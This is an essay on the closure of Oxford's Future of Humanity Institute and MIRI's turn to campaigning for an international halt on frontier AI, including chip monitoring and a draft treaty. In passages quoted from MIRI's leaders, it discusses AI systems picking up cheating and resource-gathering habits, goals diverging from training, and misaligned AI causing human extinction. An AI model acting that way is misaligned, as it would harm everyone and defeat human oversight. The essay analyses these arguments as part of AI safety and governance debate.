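Other former staff reject the idea that Bostrom simply disregarded the rules. One told Ough that Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules", referring to the ban on contacting his colleagues during his suspension. He could have followed direct orders scrupulously and still had no patience for everyday procedures. Another, who worked at FHI for three and a half years and also had to manage its relations with the Faculty, respects Ó hÉigeartaigh's account but divides the blame differently and remembers the atmosphere at Oxford as hostile.

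Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in 2023 that FHI should appoint a second director with real authority. He had played a similar role himself, maintaining relations with the university and talking Bostrom out of ideas that would needlessly annoy it. On this view, Bostrom could have stayed if FHI had someone who could overrule him on administrative matters, and it would have needed that person before 2020.

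Poor management alone doesn't explain the timing, because FHI was already irritating the Faculty in 2011 and the Faculty still let it grow for most of the following decade. By 2020 the institute was much larger and had a new kind of funding.

### Different ideas of good work

Bowerman told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". A researcher who spent two years on an unusual idea and published it as a web report might be a success at FHI but look unproductive to the Faculty.

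In FHI's first years, Sandberg writes, the staff felt strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would recognise. They needed academic grants, and the panels that appointed new researchers included Faculty members from outside FHI. After 2017, Open Philanthropy's money came with far fewer obligations. It let FHI pursue its mission, but it also removed one of FHI's main reasons to do work that the Faculty valued. This would explain, without assuming bad faith on either side, why relations got worse as FHI became more successful.

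The institute and the Faculty also thought about hiring differently. Bostrom told Ough that the Faculty would hire somebody to teach ancient philosophy and then hire a replacement when that person retired 40 years later. He was exaggerating, but if FHI's contracts averaged two and a half years, a single post there would need sixteen appointments or renewals over the same 40 years. With about 40 staff, that would mean a lot of paperwork for an office that normally deals with philosophers in permanent posts. This could explain Sandberg's remark about the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring, even if the Faculty had no ill will.

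Ough writes that FHI became larger than the Faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. He gives no headcount for the Faculty, and the comparison may only hold for its own employees, since colleges employ many of Oxford's philosophers at least in part. Either way, the Faculty was responsible for a growing number of people whose work lay outside its expertise.

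FHI was also in a hurry. In his paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it would be an enormous loss. Ough suggests that people who take this argument seriously could see inefficiency as a profound wrong. This may explain some of the staff's anger, though people who don't accept the argument could also resent 308 emails.

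These differences led to misunderstandings. Sandberg admits that FHI several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take its messages. He recommends that a future institute find friendly insiders who can translate between the two cultures. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings had probably served that purpose.

It is harder to tell whether the Faculty also looked down on FHI's research. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it", but this was an outsider's impression. One alumnus wondered whether people were jealous of FHI's success, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected personal grudges against the wider movement, but neither offered evidence.

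If the Faculty did have a low opinion of the research, the reason may have been its quality rather than envy or snobbery. Cremer, who knew the institute from the inside, told Ough that much of FHI's work was of low quality and might even harm people's understanding of global risk. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, disagrees. He doubts some of FHI's older AI forecasts but says Bostrom and his colleagues backed up their fame with significant research.

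The Faculty was open to research on large questions about the future, so it probably objected to FHI's way of working, or to its people, more than to its subject. The Global Priorities Institute, which had the same host but a more conventional academic style, outlived FHI. Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab inside the Faculty, with an entirely new staff. Ough notes with some irony that the lab promised "big-picture thinking" about AI.

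### The scandals

By late 2023, Oxford had reasons to worry about its association with FHI. The university had publicly condemned the views in Bostrom's email in the strongest terms. Bankman-Fried's fraud had discredited effective altruism, a movement that shared many of FHI's ideas and had offices in the same building. If Oxford wanted to protect its reputation, it could let FHI's last contracts run out.

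But the collapse of FTX, like the publication of the email, came too late to explain the freeze or most of FHI's decline. An explanation based mainly on reputation would need an earlier embarrassment. One candidate is Elon Musk, who praised *Superintelligence* and helped to fund FHI's work on AI safety in 2015. Ough writes that Musk's enthusiasm later became a hazard for FHI's reputation, and after the closure the Guardian described Bostrom in a headline as "Elon Musk-backed". Another is effective altruism, in which the Faculty had apparently never taken much pride. However, Ough doesn't report that either association influenced the freeze, which began before FHI moved in with effective altruist organisations.

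The scandals probably did more harm by isolating FHI. Bostrom's suspension meant that for months nobody at the institute could repair its relationship with the faculty. According to the anonymous 2023 post, a biosecurity researcher resigned in protest at Bostrom's conduct, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI's neighbour in Trajan House, condemned his words. FHI had already annoyed Oxford's leadership by appealing to the vice-chancellor.

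Oxford cleared Bostrom in August 2023, which made it difficult to cite the email as a reason for closing FHI. But FHI needed new contracts to survive, and somebody at Oxford would have had to argue for them only months after the university finished investigating FHI's director.

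## Why did MIRI put communication and policy ahead of technical research?

MIRI put communication and policy first because its leaders lost faith in their own research and then found the public more willing to listen than they had expected. In December 2020 MIRI reported that its main research programme had largely failed, and for the next two years it had no plan its leaders really believed in. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists and politicians began to take seriously the idea that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI concluded that an international halt to AI development was unlikely, but a better hope than solving alignment in time.

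MIRI explained its change of strategy at length, which Oxford never did for its decision to close the Future of Humanity Institute. The research that failed is harder to judge because MIRI kept most of it private.

### The research programme of 2017

MIRI could not speed up its agent foundations work much by hiring, because the work needed a rare kind of mathematician. In 2017 it started a programme that ordinary good engineers could help with. In that year's fundraising post, MIRI (2017) advertised for software engineers and said it was generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed.

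Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the programme a year later in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). Most modern AI comes from gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers little by little until the system performs well. Developers can read the numbers but don't know why the system behaves as it does. Soares wrote that MIRI was looking for an entirely different foundation, one that people could understand and direct from the start. It also wanted to make parts of an AI's thinking transparent and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet set up on a computer.

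Soares doubted that researchers could make existing methods safe by improving them, and used evolution to explain why. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but the people it produced invented birth control. He feared that gradient descent would likewise produce a very capable AI whose goals differed from those its developers had trained it for.

The programme's immediate aim was "deconfusion", Soares's term for learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. When he was ten, he could not understand how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity. By twenty he could, because he had learned coherent concepts that mathematicians had already worked out. He thought that AI researchers were similarly confused about ideas such as "optimisation" and would need better concepts before they could reliably aim a powerful AI at anything.

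Progress of this kind is hard to measure. Soares admitted that most outsiders would see the work as only of academic interest, and that MIRI had few concrete demonstrations to offer. He was still optimistic, and wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die out soon.

### Research that outsiders could not see

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it specifically decided to release them.

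Soares mainly worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation and doesn't make computers faster, so an alignment result like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to the development of machine learning, though nobody could have foreseen this when the theory was new. He thought MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble.

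Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. Some had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares added that half-finished ideas were of little use to others and that explaining them took time.

He expected substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and show donors what their money was funding. The lack of criticism was probably the most serious, because the programme had few practical results to test its ideas against and the researchers would mostly have to notice their own mistakes.

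Soares also ruled out the strategy that MIRI would later adopt. He wrote that MIRI's focus was not on "any other form of influence, persuasion, or field-building". He argued that many people concerned about AI safety were already doing outreach and that MIRI's comparative advantage was in research.

### The failure of 2020

In late 2019, MIRI still described its research team as "growing fast", and one new researcher was due to start in February 2020. But that December it admitted it was disappointed with the programme's concrete results.

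A year later Soares wrote, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They had also been moving so slowly that Soares thought AI as capable as people might arrive before they finished, in which case it was better to give up and try something else.

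MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gave a milder description, reporting less concrete progress than expected. Outsiders could not tell which description was fairer because they had never seen the work. For the same reason, we can learn little from the failure about whether others could succeed with a similar approach.

Only the 2017 programme had failed. Some of its staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size.

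Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. MIRI reported that donors gave about $6.4 million in 2020 and that it spent just over $7.4 million. Despite this deficit, MIRI chose not to hold a fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans before asking donors for more.

After the failure, MIRI considered doing more research before it turned to public campaigning. It listed three possible futures: housing a wider range of research, committing to an entirely new approach, or carrying ideas from the old programme into a new one. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other groups, so they saw little point in joining another group's programme.

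### Two years without a plan

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for better ideas, debated with other researchers and wrote down its background views. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He thought people could only hope he was wrong about something important and prepare to take advantage if he was.

In 2022 he made this pessimism much more widely known. In an April Fools' Day post on LessWrong, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". MIRI never adopted such a strategy, but many readers took the despair behind the joke to be real. In June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons why he expected people to lose control of advanced AI and die. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people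 can.)

Soares later recalled that morale at MIRI was low in these years and that he saw few hopeful paths. His account suggests that by 2022 MIRI had stopped being an ambitious research institute but had not yet taken on a new role. Consistent with this, MIRI (2024) mentions "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in 2021 and 2022 in its end-of-year update, and its yearly spending fell about 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

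### The opening after ChatGPT

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and its successor GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. This made them gloomier, because it suggested that developers might build dangerous AI with few or no further breakthroughs.

The public's reaction had the opposite effect. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023, and in March he published an article in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new AI training runs. According to Harlan Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Two of the best-known AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then signed a one-sentence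 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

MIRI had long avoided the general public. According to one employee, the prevailing view there had been that talk of powerful AI would only excite people and make them build it faster. MIRI's staff were also used to people in the technology industry dismissing their arguments, and had wrongly expected everyone else to do the same. The same employee wrote "I think it's time to freak them out" about the public in the comments on *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*, the post where MIRI (2023) first announced its change of focus.

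This evidence shows that people were paying attention, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed. Some of the readers behind the week of high traffic on TIME's website came to mock the article. Yudkowsky had written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics seized on the line. A MIRI employee who had helped to edit the article later called the wording a mistake because it could have been clearer. MIRI's staff also cited polls. The interest of politicians was harder to dismiss. In December 2023 Malo Bourgon of MIRI attended a private forum with US senators. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

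### New leaders

By then Bourgon was running MIRI. He had managed its daily operations for years, and in February 2023 he began to take over from Soares as its head. MIRI made the change official in June and announced it in October.

| Person | Earlier role | Role from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon | Chief operating officer | Chief executive |
| Nate Soares | Executive director | President |
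| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Board member | Chair of the board |
| Alex Vermeer | Operations | Chief operating officer |
| Lisa Thiergart | Researcher elsewhere | Research manager |
| Gretta Duleba | Relationship counsellor, formerly a manager at Google | Communications manager |

Soares called the handover largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", but he also gave a strategic reason. The new interest in AI had created social and political opportunities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

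Yudkowsky and Soares kept their influence. MIRI said that Yudkowsky became chair because his views already strongly influenced its strategy. The board also gave him, Soares and Bourgon separate research budgets because they disagreed about which technical work was promising. The budgets were a modest way to keep some research going, and they suggest that by 2023 MIRI no longer had a research programme that all its leaders supported.

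### The argument of January 2024

MIRI (2024) set out its full reasoning in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which Bourgon wrote. The argument has five steps.

1. Developers may soon build AI that is smarter than people. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate for AGI was nine years, although one person said 52.
2. If they build it before anyone knows how to align it, the likely result is human extinction.
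3. Researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment in time.
4. Governments have become more willing to consider strong measures.
5. An international agreement to halt progress towards such AI is therefore the best remaining hope, because it would give people the time they need.

The third step depends on comparing the time alignment research needs with the time left before the AI is built. In *Written statement*, prepared for the senators, Bourgon (2023) wrote that alignment might plausibly take several generations of large-scale research. If the nine-year estimate is even roughly right, no realistic increase in funding could get the research done in time, and the only option is to delay the AI.

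MIRI wrote that efforts to bring about a halt "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of looked worse. To refute this argument, critics therefore had to show that something else was more likely to work, not just that governments would probably refuse to halt.

MIRI now had three objectives: to make an international halt to AI development more likely, to explain its views to a broad audience, and to continue a portfolio of research. The communication was meant to support the policy work, and Bourgon wrote that both would probably take priority over research. If governments weren't yet ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls that would let them stop development later.

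Bourgon explained in his statement to the senators how a halt might work. Training an advanced AI takes a huge number of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to make. Governments could register the chips, keep them in a limited number of large data centres and monitor their use. The United States would lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI, and export controls would keep advanced chips from everyone else. Bourgon wanted no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

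MIRI's leaders wanted the time gained from a halt for different purposes. The update mentions giving alignment researchers longer to work, but a footnote explains that Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt the problem at their present level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. A halt would then also have to last long enough to develop the enhancement technology, which does not yet exist.

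### "Shut it down"

In May 2024 Duleba published the communications strategy, in which MIRI (2024) stated its objective more bluntly. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down, worldwide, the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. It still wanted people to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, once they knew how to do it safely.

Duleba rejected the usual way of influencing legislation, in which campaigners ask for a little and trade concessions. She feared that legislators would reduce a law meant to prevent extinction to an ineffective compromise. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. This view is too strong, because governments sometimes adopt drastic measures for other reasons, such as fear of a rival or anger about lost jobs. But it explains why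 MIRI put explaining the danger before lobbying.

People had advised Duleba to make MIRI's tone more diplomatic and not to risk its credibility by seeming weird. She replied that many organisations already took that approach, and that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. MIRI would say what it believed and accept that some people might stop inviting it.

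MIRI aimed its strategy mainly at policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, particularly those with a background in national security, and the general public, because elected politicians have reason to heed the public's demands. It kept addressing technical experts, partly because they could catch its errors. Duleba planned to start with material that would stay useful for years, including a new website and a short book for general readers. MIRI would not organise protests, build demonstrations of frightening AI, or try to make Yudkowsky more famous. His time was already scarce, and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

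The research that MIRI was expanding had also changed by this time. In the April 2024 newsletter, Stewart announced a technical governance team to research technical means by which governments could verify and enforce rules on AI. The team had two members, and MIRI hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year.

### Is alignment really out of reach?

Readers challenged almost every step of MIRI's argument, and MIRI's staff replied directly to some of the challenges. The claim that alignment will not be solved in time matters most, because without it MIRI had no strong reason to give technical research a lower priority.

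One reader of MIRI's (2024) update on LessWrong thought the alignment problem could be solved within ten years. By this reader's count, only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to it, and many of them shared the same assumptions. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades searching for the ether, the substance supposed to carry light, and the field looked stuck until Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search. If alignment researchers are making a similar mistake, their lack of progress is little evidence of how hard the problem is.

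The objection is a good one, especially when applied to MIRI's record. The failure of a small group that worked in private for three years and could not say why it had failed is weak evidence about what a larger and more varied field could do. But the reader's examples are all scientists who succeeded, and many other problems have resisted clever people for centuries. A sudden breakthrough is possible, which is a reason to keep funding unusual research, but Einstein had no deadline, and nobody can plan on a breakthrough arriving within nine years.

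MIRI's leaders also had different reasons for their pessimism. Yudkowsky had written that civilisation in its present form would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, partly because its institutions could not tell real progress from bogus work. Soares compared the problem to mastering an ordinary scientific field and denied that it was extraordinarily hard. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the difficult parts. On his view, MIRI might have done as much good by persuading researchers to change what they worked on, although he did not expect most of them to be convinced before it was too late.

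The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that anyone could be so sure this far in advance about how difficult alignment would be. He recalled that in 2011 he had thought MIRI overconfident about how quickly it could solve alignment, and he suspected that it was now overconfident in the opposite direction. He also warned that if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI would lose credibility and might damage the reputation of everyone else who wanted a pause.

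A MIRI employee answered that people should indeed trust the institute less if its predictions failed. The employee added that policymakers don't need to be as pessimistic as MIRI. They can check for themselves that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it.

That reply defends the call for a halt better than it defends MIRI's change of priorities. Wei Dai himself put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, and thought this more than enough to justify something like a pause. So a government could reasonably support a halt without believing that alignment research is hopeless. An institute needs to be much more pessimistic than Wei Dai to justify moving its own effort out of alignment research.

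### Would misaligned AI kill everyone?

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, objected to the second step when he commented on the communications strategy that MIRI (2024) posted on LessWrong. He put the chance of doom this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused AI. He thought their arguments relied on analogies and rarely produced predictions that anyone could test before the disaster. He also expected AI to be very good for people alive today, so he thought a shutdown would deprive them of large benefits.

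Yudkowsky responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone playing chess against a very strong program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the program will make. Barnett replied that the comparison assumes the hardest part, which is that AI will be a single opponent that wants to win. Another commenter added that a sound theory of the distant future usually predicts something about the years in between. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month.

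The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who holds a milder version of MIRI's view, partly defended MIRI. He argued that its theory and more optimistic rival theories make the same predictions until it is almost too late, so the lack of early tests counts against both equally. This seems right, but if the evidence can't separate the theories, it also can't justify the confidence with which Duleba wrote that AI would kill everyone. Barnett's objection weakens the case for MIRI's certainty, which was part of its public message, more than the case for its concern.

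### Could governments agree to a halt?

When MIRI announced its new leaders in 2023, one commenter doubted that public opinion could stop a technology with so much military value. The commenter thought AI might matter to the balance of power between the United States and China as nuclear weapons had. The commenter also suspected that even strong public opposition in the 1940s and 1950s would not have stopped nuclear weapons, and might only have led people to develop them in secret.

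MIRI accepted much of this. It called the difficulties of such an agreement obvious, and wrote that they were why it had until recently placed more hope in technical research. But it argued that even a failed campaign could be useful, because governments would respond faster to a serious but survivable AI disaster if laws and technical controls had already been prepared.

The off switch is the strongest part of MIRI's case, because it could be useful even to people who think a halt would be premature. It is less clear that the coalition would work. Bourgon wrote that export controls could make it "essentially impossible" for outsiders to train dangerous systems. That would hold only while those countries could neither make nor smuggle in enough advanced chips, and only if developers did not learn to train such systems with far fewer chips.

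Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, dissented in a footnote to the update. For the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from hoping for substantial regulation. She also thought officials needed technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones.

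### Was MIRI the right institute for the job?

Even if a halt was the best hope, it made sense for MIRI to campaign for one only if its own staff could make more difference that way than by doing research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt has a 5% chance of happening and a research breakthrough has a 1% chance. If MIRI's campaign would raise the chance of a halt by 0.01 percentage points, and its research would raise the chance of a breakthrough by 0.1 percentage points, MIRI should stick to research.

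Some readers who welcomed the change raised a similar worry, that MIRI had recruited people for their technical knowledge and their interest in solving alignment, while policy work requires different skills. Thiergart agreed in part, and wrote that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Soares had also cited comparative advantage in 2018 to explain why MIRI should leave outreach to others.

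In October 2023 a MIRI staff member described direct discussions with policymakers as "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". American law also limits how much of its budget a charity with MIRI's tax status can spend on influencing legislation, including paid staff time. MIRI therefore planned to focus on the public and to advise allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington. A commenter pointed out that MIRI could set up a sister organisation with a different tax status and fewer restrictions.

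MIRI mainly hired new people to do the communications work, so it did not have to turn mathematicians into campaigners. Duleba found hiring difficult because she wanted excellent communicators who argued carefully and shared MIRI's outlook. MIRI was still starting again in a field where it had little experience, and giving up some of the advantage it had built up in technical research. The main asset it could bring was Yudkowsky's ability to attract attention, but Duleba was trying to make MIRI less dependent on him.

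The decision also hurt other researchers' morale. One commenter argued that by "giving up" MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Another found the decision demoralising too, but replied that people should do what they think will work rather than keep up a hopeless effort just to encourage others. That is a fair defence of MIRI's honesty, but it doesn't answer the objection if MIRI was wrong to think the research was hopeless.

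### How sudden was the change?

In 2018 Soares told readers that MIRI's work did not mean outreach, but less than six years later Duleba was planning a campaign to shut down all frontier AI development. Soares's statement did not fully fit MIRI's history, since the institute had once put building a community ahead of research.

The change was also slow. Three years passed between the admission of failure in December 2020 and the strategy update of January 2024. By then Yudkowsky had been campaigning in the media for almost a year, and MIRI had already announced in October 2023 that technical research was no longer its top priority. MIRI seems to have tried public communication first and made it a strategy when the response was better than expected. In January Bourgon wrote that policy and communication would "likely" come before research, and by May Duleba treated that as settled.

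The change must have looked more abrupt to outsiders. MIRI had kept its research private since 2018, held no fundraiser after 2019 and sent no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024. As late as December 2024, a forum user called Roko, who had found only old papers and a workshop from 2018 on its website, asked what MIRI had been doing for the past year. A member of the communications team replied that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

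## What has MIRI done since, and can it pay for it?

MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to AI development and works out how governments could enforce one. In 2025 it published a draft agreement, and its two best-known members published a bestselling book. It can pay for this work for several years, mainly because two donors gave it $12.9 million in early 2026. The campaign has attracted a lot of attention, but no government has adopted MIRI's plan. There is little evidence that MIRI caused the wider alarm about AI in 2026.

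### The two teams

MIRI (2025) reported in its fundraising post that its communications team had about seven full-time employees at the end of 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky. The technical governance team worked on how to halt AI development, and a few people still did alignment research. For 2026 MIRI planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research. The research budget includes most of the governance work, so alignment gets only part of the $2.3 million.

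MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help other people use what it already had. It also wanted to respond faster to the news, and this soon produced a lot of new material. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a service that publishes daily news and commentary on AI. The service also covers jobs, robots and privacy, and MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will stay for the arguments about extinction. This approach is gentler than Duleba's 2024 strategy, which relied on stating the danger bluntly.

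The governance team mostly studies how countries could verify that others are keeping an agreement. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* lists work on how to tell whether chips are training a new AI or only running an existing one, and on how to catch people who secretly train an AI across many sites. The team had six papers accepted for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. It also set up a research fellowship for newcomers.

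### A halt led by the United States and China

The team's most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from November 2025. It describes a coalition that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition together, whereas Bourgon, in his 2023 statement to the senators, had wanted the United States to lead it.

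They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanction those that refused to join.

The rules depend on how much calculation goes into training an AI. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

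- Nobody could train an AI with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone could train an AI with less than 10^22 FLOP.

The upper limit is strict enough to stop anyone from training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models like it.

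To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by following supply chains, measuring power consumption and listening to whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to the large data centres. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep together more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

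Under this last rule, a small hidden cluster could break the monitoring rule quite easily but would take a long time to train a banned model. If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations per second, sixteen of them would need about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. The greater danger is that somebody links many such clusters together, which is presumably why the team has since studied distributed training.

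Chip controls would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, after about 15 months developers could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the upper limit. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative here. They think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

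The threefold estimate may be much too low. An analysis posted on the team's blog in December 2025 suggested that "catch-up" progress might be 60-fold per year. If that figure applies here, the 15 months would shrink to about four. That would strengthen the argument for banning the research but also make the ban harder to rely on, since a few people who evaded it could soon make the chip limits useless.

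The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They accept that the agreement would have serious costs:

- People would lose the benefits of more capable AI.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.
- Inspections could expose secrets.
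- Governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers.

On the last point, they reply that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people would control it, which would be far worse. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would be accepting surveillance to prevent a dictatorship they don't expect.

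Scher and colleagues also argue for a halt more cautiously than MIRI usually does. They say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, so governments need not share MIRI's near-certainty. This seems right, but a government would also have to believe that the agreement would work and that enforcing it would not start a war. The proposal allows countries to go beyond sanctions if a rogue project continues, but does not specify how far. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

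They believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but admit the political will does not exist. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter rules later.

### Policy work and the limits on lobbying

MIRI's staff have presented their ideas to several governments and international bodies. In 2024 and 2025 the governance team joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. In late November 2025 Bourgon testified before a Canadian House of Commons committee. Aaron Scher, first author on the draft agreement, spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. The team also answers government requests for comment and publicly welcomed a US Senate bill on evaluating the risks of advanced AI.

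As a 501(c)(3) charity, MIRI can do only a limited amount of lobbying, and it can choose between two tests in US tax law. Under the first, which is vague, lobbying must not be a substantial part of what the charity does. The second limits lobbying spending to 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with the total capped at $1 million. If all of the $7.1 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2025 counted, its limit would be about $505,000. It could spend at most a quarter of that on urging the public to lobby.

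These limits cover only attempts to influence specific legislation, so MIRI can warn the public about AI, or publish a treaty that no government is negotiating, without using its allowance. In June 2026 MIRI urged readers to ask their representatives to support an international halt. It did not tie the request to a bill, so this probably didn't count either. The limits would matter more if Congress took up a bill that MIRI badly wanted passed.

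### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anybody builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They start from Soares's older point that developers cannot reliably choose the goals of an AI they train. Soares explained the next step to the Brazilian magazine Exame in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), saying that an AI that learns to solve hundreds of millions of hard problems will pick up whatever habits help, including cheating and gathering resources. It could then destroy people without hating them, by outcompeting them for the same resources.

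The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI reported this rank but not how many copies were sold, and a bestseller rank is weak evidence of how many people read a book. By June 2026 the book was available in seven languages besides English. Producing and promoting it cost MIRI far more than it brought in.

Public figures who rarely agree with each other endorsed the book, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. By MIRI's own account, some journalists called it a must-read and others dismissed it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared MIRI's bluntness with the moderate language that other people worried about AI prefer. He noticed that each side sincerely believes its position and also thinks it is better publicity.

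Soares has since made the book's title sound less absolute. He told Exame that it is like warning passengers that everyone will die if their bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but they should stop it before they argue about the odds. In the book, he and Yudkowsky insist that they are not exaggerating. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the chance of being saved is very small. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%. That figure includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in time, so the risk if somebody does can be much higher. The same article gives Hinton's estimate for the decade as about 10%.

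### How long can MIRI pay?

MIRI lived mostly on savings from 2022 to 2025. In 2021 it took in $25.6 million and spent $6.8 million, according to the charity database Intellispect. Contributions then fell to $1.6 million in 2022 and $1.2 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For 2024, ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists revenue of $1.53 million and expenses of $6.51 million, a shortfall of about $5 million. MIRI had projected expenses of $5.6 million. The difference may be because the tax return counts some costs differently, or because MIRI underestimated its spending.

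In its 2024 end-of-year update, MIRI expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves. It reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and forecast $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025. At the forecast rate, the reserves would last about 2.3 to 2.5 years, a little more than the two years that MIRI tries to keep.

A year later MIRI's finances were worse. It expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025 and have $10 million left, and it wanted to grow. The median projection for its 2026 budget was $8 million, and the higher projections exceeded $10 million. It needed $16 million to cover two years at $8 million a year, so it set out to raise the missing $6 million in its first fundraiser since 2019.

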